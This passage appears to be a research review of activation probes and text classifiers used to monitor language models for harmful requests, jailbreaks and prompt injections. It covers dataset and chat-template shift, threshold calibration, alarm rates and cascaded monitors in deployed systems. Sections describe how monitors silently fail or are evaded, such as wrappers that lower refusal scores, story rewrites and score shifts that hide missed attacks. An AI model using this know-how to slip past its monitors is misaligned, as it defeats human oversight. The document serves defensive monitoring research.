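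The recovery after paraphrasing may also have occurred because rewriting made the cleaned prompts less familiar. The probes labelled most unfamiliar text as harmless, including most of HarmBench. Paraphrasing the harmful originals as well would have tested this explanation. If the probes then labelled those as harmless too, the recovery would be weak evidence that the probes could recognise harmless content.

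The success of word-count classifiers doesn't show that the probes use the same cues, because two classifiers can use different cues and both score close to 100%. A better test would compare the two methods' errors on individual prompts or score both on unseen datasets, but Wang and colleagues report word-count results only within datasets.

A model may be able to recognise harm even when a probe fails. When Wang and colleagues asked three of the models directly whether a prompt was malicious, the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench. The question may have led the models to work out the answer, as in prompted probing, so this doesn't prove that the information was in the activations the probes read. But it makes the training data a more likely cause of the failure than the models, since nothing in that data required a probe to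 distinguish a harmful request from a harmless one with the same sentence pattern.

### Comparing a probe with a word classifier

Word-only classifiers are useful baselines, although they can't show what a probe has learned. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) counts a probe's accuracy as evidence of information inside the model only to the extent that it exceeds both the accuracy of always guessing the most common class and that of a classifier trained on the prompt's text with the same labels. If the text classifier reached 93% accuracy, only two percentage points of a probe's 95% accuracy would count as evidence.

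On many safety datasets, text classifiers already score so high that methods using activations can improve on them only slightly. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) trained TF-IDF classifiers on single words and word pairs, and found AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.98 for toxicity and jailbreaking. For sentiment, where simple word counts fail on phrases such as "not bad", the text classifier scored 0.83 and a method using activations scored 0.97.

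Tsatsos compared probes with text classifiers on a harder dataset, XSTest. He trained both on it, each time holding out one type of safe question together with the unsafe questions that use the same alarming words. His best text classifier, which counted short sequences of characters, had an AUROC of 0.728, and the probes on four base models beat it by 0.15 to 0.20. Wang and colleagues had found false-positive rates of up to 80% on the same test set. The studies differ in several ways, but one likely reason for the different results is that Tsatsos's training data had alarming words in both safe and unsafe questions.

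The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank on OR-Bench, which neither had seen in training. The text classifier scored 0.640 there, and the probes scored 0.03 to 0.20 higher. This is a reason to compare them on held-out data as well as on the original dataset.

Kale and Vishwanath found that the choice of threshold can determine which classifier looks better. They trained a TF-IDF classifier on the same matched data as their probe, then tested both on applications not included in training. The table shows the median percentage of successful attacks each caught.

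| How the operator sets the threshold | Probe | Text classifier |
|---|---|---|
| On normal traffic in the training applications | 82% | 38% |
| On normal traffic in the new application | 74% | 87% |

In both rows, the threshold flags 1% of the normal traffic used to set it. The probe was much better when the operator kept the old threshold, but worse when they set a new one. Its main advantage in new applications was that its threshold transferred.

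A baseline text classifier that reads only the user's words gives the same score under every chat template, because the template is not part of its input. Template invariance is therefore a reason to prefer a probe only if the probe also separates harmful from harmless requests better than the classifier does.

### Leaving out one dataset at a time

Fomin (2026) ran the most systematic held-out test of this kind in *When Benchmarks Lie*. He collected 18 public datasets with 105,000 prompts, including harmful requests, jailbreaks, prompt injections, attempts to extract a secret password and harmless text. He merged two similar datasets, leaving 17, then trained a logistic regression probe on 16 of them and tested it on the one left out, repeating this for each dataset. The table compares the resulting AUROCs with those from random splits.

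| Model | Random split | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

Fomin reports gaps of 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points, although the rounded figures for the last model give 16.9. He chose each model's layer and token position partly based on results on the left-out datasets, which may make the right-hand column slightly optimistic.

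Six of the 17 datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only benign ones, so recognising a prompt's dataset often reveals its label. But accuracy also fell on the five datasets with a substantial share of both classes, by a weighted average of 12.5 points, when each was left out of training.

The AUROCs in the table pool scores from all the left-out datasets, so they reflect both shifts between datasets and poor ranking within them. Fomin's results for individual datasets show both problems. On Llama-3.1-8B, the AUROC within the six mixed datasets ranged from 0.655 to 0.994, so the ranking was poor in some of them. The best threshold ranged from 0.01 to 0.73 on a probability scale, so a default of 0.5 would have been badly wrong for some datasets even where the ranking was good.

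Fomin and Wang and colleagues both tested Llama-3.1-8B on AdvBench and HarmBench:

| Training data | AdvBench | HarmBench |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions | 15.2% | 7.5% |
| Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval | 41.7% | 29.0% |
| Fomin's 16 other datasets | 90.8% | 42.8% |

More varied training data probably accounts for much of the improvement, though the two studies also used different classifiers and slightly different token positions. Part of the improvement comes from training on similar datasets, because Fomin trained his probe on HarmBench before testing it on AdvBench, and vice versa. When he left both out of training, accuracy on the two together fell from 71.1% to 44.6%.

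Probe performance on one model also does little to predict performance on another. At the default threshold, the probe on Llama-3.1-8B detected 98.9% of the attacks in InjecAgent, a dataset of prompt injections in tool outputs, while the probe on Qwen3.5-2B detected none.

To see whether dataset-specific features caused the gap, Fomin trained a probe on sparse autoencoder features from Llama-3.1-8B and measured how each feature's weight changed when he left out a dataset:

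r_j = min over i of w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / w_j

Here w_j is feature j's weight with all the data, and w_j⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight without dataset i. A value near 1 means the feature matters about equally whichever dataset is missing. A value below 0.5 means at least half of the feature's weight depends on a single dataset, and Fomin calls such a feature a shortcut. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 were shortcuts.

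Removing those 14 features changed the AUROC on left-out datasets by only 0.1 percentage points, so Fomin does not claim that they cause the gap. But the result doesn't rule out shortcuts in general. The autoencoder has 131,072 features, and a classifier could use them to identify which dataset a prompt came from with 96.6% accuracy. The remaining features may well carry the same information as the 14 he removed.

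Fomin also tried removing dataset information from the raw activations by projecting out the 16 directions that best predicted the dataset. This lowered average accuracy on left-out datasets by 1.75 points, whereas removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. Detection rose by 21.4 points on one set of email injections and fell by 34.4 points on InjecAgent. Some loss is expected because most of the datasets contain only one class. Six other corrections, including reweighting the examples and training against a dataset classifier, changed average accuracy by between −1.0 and +0.7 points.

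The two studies are good evidence that a score from a random split is a poor guide to performance on a new dataset, and that a threshold may not transfer even when the ranking does. They are weaker evidence about the cause. Wang and colleagues show that sentence patterns and alarming words can produce false alarms, but not that these account for the missed attacks. Fomin shows that datasets can be identified very well from the activations, but removing that information did not close the gap. Neither study refitted its probes on the unseen datasets or scored a word-count classifier trained on the same folds, so we don't know how much of the gap a better-trained linear probe could close.

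### From datasets to chat templates

A new dataset differs in topics, wording, length and labelling rules, and often in the text around the request. In Fomin's benchmark, every password-extraction prompt has the same system message, and the InjecAgent prompts include tool definitions and an earlier tool call. Holding out one of these datasets therefore also holds out its format. But Fomin used each model's own chat template throughout, and Wang and colleagues do not mention a chat template, so the gaps they report can't be read as estimates of the effect of a template change. Changing the template might reduce the probe's performance less, since the requests stay the same, or more, if the probe reads activations at the tokens that change.

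Some results suggest that probes can work on a new format. *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026) trained harmfulness probes either on dataset examples inserted into templates or on the model's own messages. On Qwen3-14B, the two kinds of probe reached similar AUROCs of 0.959 and 0.971 on the same benchmark, which the paper takes as a sign that they did not overfit to formatting. However, this experiment compared training formats without holding out each template in turn.

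The closest experiments each omit one part of this test. Jayabahu compared frozen and refitted probes across system prompts, but the probes were trained to detect a secret bit rather than harmfulness. Chowdhury and colleagues varied the role-play wrapper but not the chat template, and Tsatsos varied only the model.

No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test on chat templates held out of training while keeping the set of harmful and harmless requests the same. Such a test should begin with variants that may occur when one model is in use, such as a missing system message, a new date, added tool definitions or a different setting for thinking mode. Running Llama with Qwen's template would be a harsher test and harder to interpret, because a foreign template can make the model itself perform worse. Testing 500 matched pairs with ten templates would take modest compute, since the model would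 run once on each of 10,000 prompts without generating replies.

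## Setting thresholds and running a monitor when templates change

Live traffic has no labels, so the operator of a running monitor can't compute its AUROC. The operator sees only the alarms, and after a template change these can give a misleading picture of how well the monitor works.

### What the operator sees when a monitor fails

Suppose a service receives a million harmless requests each day. A threshold that flags 1% of them produces 10,000 false alarms, which would take about 333 hours to review at two minutes each. If a new template raises the false-positive rate to 3%, there are 30,000 false alarms a day, and reviewing them would take 1,000 hours.

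A small shift in the scores is enough to do this. The table starts from template A in the earlier example, with the threshold set to give 1% false positives. Two new templates each shift every score by 0.45 standard deviations, one up and one down.

| | Before the change | Scores higher | Scores lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 1% | 3% | 0.28% |
| False alarms a day | 10,000 | 30,000 | 2,800 |
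| Harmful requests caught, out of 1,000 | 750 | 870 | 590 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 7% | 2.8% | 17% |

The upward shift adds a lot of review work, but it is easy to notice. The downward shift lets through another 160 harmful requests a day, yet reviewers would probably welcome it because they have fewer alarms to check and a larger share of them are real. If only a tenth of the traffic uses the new template, the downward shift cuts false alarms from 10,000 to 9,280, which an operator could easily mistake for ordinary variation.

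Resetting the threshold corrects both shifts, but it doesn't help if the scores no longer separate unsafe inputs from safe ones. *SpecGuard* (2026) describes a case that resetting could fix, although its detector looks for hidden backdoors and doesn't read activations. Scores for ordinary queries varied between chat, maths, code and summarisation, so a threshold set on one could be badly wrong on another. But queries that triggered a backdoor scored far below ordinary ones on average in all four, and the AUROC was still 0.874 on summarisation, the hardest case.

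A monitor that relies on a refusal score stops raising alerts when the operator most needs them, because a wrapper that gets the model to comply also lowers the score. Lowering the threshold doesn't help if harmless role-play scores just as low.

### How far thresholds move

Most measurements of threshold transfer involve changes in traffic, not in the chat template. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors that use a model's internals on four chat models. The thresholds were set to flag 5% of harmless prompts, using 200 prompts from the curated instruction set Dolly. One detector flagged 11.6% to 27.2% of harmless messages from real users in ToxicChat, depending on the model, and a linear probe on Llama-2-7B flagged 19.8%. Sampling error can't explain these rates, because a threshold set on 200 prompts would rarely flag more than 9% of harmless prompts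 from the same source.

Setting the thresholds on real traffic brought false positives back down to an acceptable level, but it also showed that the detectors missed many attacks in some families, even where the AUROC was high. Tehabsim and colleagues also found that changing a detector's stored examples to catch one family could make it worse at catching others. An operator who refits a probe for a new template should therefore retest it on every kind of attack.

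The share of text flagged at a given threshold can fall as well as rise when the type of text changes. In *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026), general text exceeded a threshold on an activation direction 10% of the time, compared with 3.8% for answers full of numbers and 12.7% for chat instructions.

*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) tests something closer to a template change, but on a guardrail that compares texts instead of reading activations. At its chosen threshold, the guardrail flagged none of 192 harmless replies during calibration. After the request templates and the format of the source documents changed, it flagged 7.8% of one model's harmless replies and 35.9% of another's. Because both changed at once, the experiment can't separate their effects. For one of the models, the higher threshold had also cut the number of real problems caught from 11 of 19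 to 1 of 19.

### Ordinary events that change a template

None of the events in the table requires an attacker, and some can happen without the monitoring team hearing of them.

| Event | What changes in the token sequence | What else can change |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Often the control tokens | The model's weights |
| New system prompt | Text before every request | The persona or task |
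| Tool definitions | Long text before the request, then tool calls and results between turns | The share of text that no user wrote |
| Reasoning mode | Tokens that open or close the thinking | Where the answer starts |
| More turns | Earlier requests, replies and closing tokens before the new request | The number of times the monitor checks |
| Third-party fine-tune | Sometimes the whole template | The model's weights |

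A new model version or a fine-tune also changes the weights, so if a probe fails afterward, the template may not be the cause. The operator still has to retest the probe, but shouldn't expect a new threshold alone to fix it.

Longer conversations also raise the number of false alarms through repetition. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, works this out for a monitor that checks n times and has a false-positive rate of p at each check. If the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

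1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each check has a 5% false-alarm rate and the checks are independent, a harmless conversation with ten checks has a 40.1% chance of at least one false alarm. At a 1% rate the chance is 9.6%, so about 96,000 in a million such conversations would have a false alarm. Scores within a conversation are usually correlated, which lowers that number, but it can't fall below 10,000. The operator should therefore set the false-alarm limit for whatever unit a reviewer has to handle, whether that is a message, a conversation or an agent's whole task.

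### A procedure for each template

1. Record the exact tokens that the model receives, including every control token, and store them with the probe.
2. Set the threshold on harmless traffic in that template.
3. Track the distribution of scores in each template, not just the number of alarms.
4. Treat a template that isn't on record as uncalibrated.
5. After every change, run a fixed set of matched pairs through the new template and compare the scores with the old ones.

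Recording only the template's name is not enough, because the same template can produce different tokens depending on the date, the tools and the settings. The software that serves the model may also build the prompt differently from the code that extracted the training activations. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) report in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on Anthropic's defences against jailbreaks, that bugs in their infrastructure sometimes acted as effective jailbreaks. They recommend testing the system end to end, since an implementation or configuration error can defeat even a perfect classifier.

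For the second step, let α be the false-positive budget, such as 1%. The threshold for template t is then

τ_t = the (1 − α) quantile of the scores of harmless requests in template t

Gao gives the minimum number of independent harmless examples m for certifying such a threshold. Suppose the operator sets it at the highest of the m scores. The true false-positive rate exceeds α only if all m scores happen to fall below the true quantile, which has a probability of (1 − α)ᵐ. To keep this below δ, the operator needs

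m ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

With δ at 5%, a 5% false-positive budget requires 59 harmless examples, a 1% budget requires 299 and a 0.1% budget requires 2,995. These are minimums because they are enough only when the threshold is set at the highest harmless score, and a threshold that high may miss many attacks. With 1,000 harmless examples and a threshold that about ten of them pass, the true false-positive rate will usually lie between 0.5% and 1.7%.

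In an experiment on web-browsing agents, Gao had only 23 independent harmless examples for calibration, too few to certify even a 10% false-alarm budget. The monitor raised no false alarms in the test only because it had no usable threshold, so Gao counts the result as an abstention rather than a success.

Even with enough examples, a threshold may not transfer. In another experiment, Gao used probes to predict whether an agent would carry out an instruction hidden in a tool's output, and ran each case ten times. Two thresholds set for a 10% false-alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. Another probe had an AUROC of 0.92, but its threshold for a 5% false-alarm rate missed all 38 cases in which the agent obeyed at least once. This result is provisional because Gao had required at least 40 such cases.

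A service whose customers write their own system prompts may have thousands of templates, most with too little traffic to calibrate separately. The operator could group templates that share control tokens, tool format and reasoning setting, then use the busiest templates in each group to check that their thresholds match.

Setting thresholds automatically from live traffic is as risky as using it for centring. If harmful requests rise to 5% of a template's traffic, a rule that always flags the top 1% of recent scores can catch at most a fifth of them. It is safer to set thresholds from a sample that people have checked or from a fixed set of harmless requests.

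Tracking the whole distribution matters most for templates with little traffic. If a template receives 200 requests a day, a 1% threshold produces about two alarms a day on average and none on 13% of days, so a drop in alarms could take a week to become clear. The median of the same 200 scores has a standard error of 0.09 standard deviations, so it would reveal a shift of 0.45 standard deviations within a day.

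However, harmless traffic can't reveal every failure. Under template C in the earlier example, the scores of harmless requests barely moved, while the scores of harmful requests fell almost to the level of the harmless ones. Because live traffic is nearly all harmless, an operator watching it would see little change even though the monitor had stopped working. The matched pairs in the fifth step would expose the problem at once. They also help explain drift, because if live scores move but the scores of the fixed pairs don't, the users have changed and the template probably hasn't.

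A monitor needs a fallback for templates it hasn't been calibrated on, because a missing score must not count as a low one. The simplest fallback is to send the request to a text classifier that doesn't see the chat template. This approach doesn't work for wrappers, because the operator can't keep a complete list of them.

### Probes in and near production

Three studies come closest to showing how probes perform in deployment. All three test some change in the text around a request, but none reports changing only the chat template.

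The probes in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* detect requests for help with cyberattacks in the input to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The Google DeepMind team trained most of them on about 3,000 mostly short prompts. They chose each threshold on other short prompts, weighting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. They then tested the probes at the same thresholds on long prompts, multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks. Most of the long prompts consisted of code, and the harmless ones averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

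| Probe | Harmless long prompts flagged | Attacks in long prompts missed | Attacks in jailbreak wrappers missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, averaged over tokens | 0.5% | 99.1% | 70.5% |
| Attention pooling | 0.0% | 87.9% | 2.4% |
| Maximum pooling with 20 heads | 82.1% | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| Selected design | 1.2% | 3.0% | 2.4% |

The first two probes failed without any warning, and the third sent the operator too many alarms. The selected design takes attention-weighted averages over windows of ten tokens and uses the highest one, so the rest of a long prompt can't dilute the signal from a short attack. Training an attention probe on long prompts also worked, but cost 22 times as much as training on short ones.

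The two silent failures may have different causes. The linear probe flagged 0.9% of the attacks and 0.5% of the harmless prompts. If both sets of scores are normally distributed with the same spread, its AUROC was only about 0.56, so no threshold would have made it work well. The attention probe flagged 12% of the attacks and none of the 812 harmless prompts. Under the same assumption, this suggests an AUROC above 0.85, so a lower threshold might have caught many more of the attacks. These estimates are rough because the linear probe flagged only a handful of prompts.

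Even the selected probe missed 26% of the attacks spread over several turns and 42% of those that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as part of a story. Gemini 2.5 Flash, used as a text classifier, missed 21% of the story attacks. People trying to evade a monitor don't choose wrappers at random, so average performance overstates the protection it gives. Google has since put probes based on this work into user-facing versions of Gemini. The test sets cover length, turns and wrappers, but not a new chat template, system prompt or model version.

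Anthropic's system watches for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe reads the activations of the protected model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, while it writes its reply. If the score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to a second classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score is

0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on production traffic for a month from December 2025 without letting it block anything. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the whole system would have refused 0.05%. Per million requests, that is about 55,000 escalations and 500 refusals. If a shift tripled the escalations, the extra 110,000 would use more computing time but would not go to human reviewers.

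People paid to find jailbreaks made about 198,000 attempts over an estimated 1,700 hours. They found one serious vulnerability but no single jailbreak that drew detailed answers to all eight target questions. This is strong evidence about wrappers, because the attackers could choose their own. It provides little evidence about chat templates, since the paper reports no test of the same probe across different templates or model versions.

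The paper also includes a small check of whether thresholds transfer. For two earlier systems that used only text classifiers, the team set thresholds to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. On production traffic, the systems refused 0.073% and 0.038%. The difference could reflect fewer harmful requests, fewer false alarms or more missed attacks, and the refusal rate alone doesn't show which.

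In the third study, *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise a broader target: conversations that could lead to significant harm, such as a request for medical advice. GPT-4o wrote the training examples and labelled six outside datasets for testing. The mean AUROC was about 0.92, but the best probe caught only 43% of high-stakes cases at 1% false positives, compared with 55% for the best language-model classifier.

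McKenzie and colleagues conclude that the probe isn't suitable as the only monitor where false alarms directly affect users. They suggest using it as a first filter, with a false-positive rate of 20% to 40%. Out of a million harmless requests, the filter would pass 200,000 to 400,000 to the next stage.

In the same study, probes trained on one style of text, such as questions or third-person statements, were about as accurate on other styles, but all of these examples came from the same synthetic dataset. Across the outside datasets, the same probe score corresponded to different true shares of high-stakes cases. Further training on as few as 32 labelled examples from the new setting improved the AUROC, which suggests that adapting a probe to a new template might also take few labels. This remains a guess because the experiments didn't vary the chat template.

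### Combining a probe with a text classifier

A text classifier should keep working when a change of chat template breaks the probe. The two may also make different mistakes when the template stays the same. On about 7,000 jailbreak attempts, Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores did with each other. Averaging the probe's scores with the classifier's stopped more attacks than averaging the two classifiers' scores, although the probe takes almost no compute to run. They chose the weights for these averages using the test data, but equal weights did nearly as well.

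McKenzie and colleagues found similar gains from combining a probe with a fine-tuned language model, even when the model had only a billion parameters and did worse than the probe when used alone. But when they prompted a model of the same size instead of fine-tuning it, adding its scores to the probe's made the results much worse. On Gemini, sending the 8% of prompts with intermediate probe scores to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than either monitor alone, though the error bars were wide.

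How much the second monitor helps after a template change depends on how the two monitors are combined. In a cascade, the classifier sees only what the probe escalates, so it can't catch anything the probe misses. If a change like template B cuts the probe's detection rate from 93% to 31%, the whole cascade can catch at most 31%, however good the classifier is. Averaging the two monitors' scores for escalated requests doesn't remove the problem. With Anthropic's weights, a template that lowered every probe score by 2 would lower the final score by 1.1.

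Choosing which requests to escalate by rank instead of by a fixed score can protect a cascade from a uniform shift in scores. McKenzie and colleagues escalated the examples closest to the median probe score, and noted that a live system could estimate the median from its recent scores. If a template moves all scores equally, the median moves with them and the same requests go to the classifier. McKenzie and colleagues don't recommend this rule for deployment, and it would fail like any other if the ranking changed.

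Running the classifier on every request would keep it from inheriting the probe's misses, but would give up most of the compute savings. A check that uses less compute is to send the classifier a random 1% of the requests that the probe didn't escalate. In the example with a million harmless and 1,000 harmful requests a day, that sample would contain about seven harmful requests if the probe caught 31%, and fewer than one if it caught 93%. A classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.1% would add about ten false alarms a day, so a person could review every alarm from the sample and tell the two catch rates apart within a few days.
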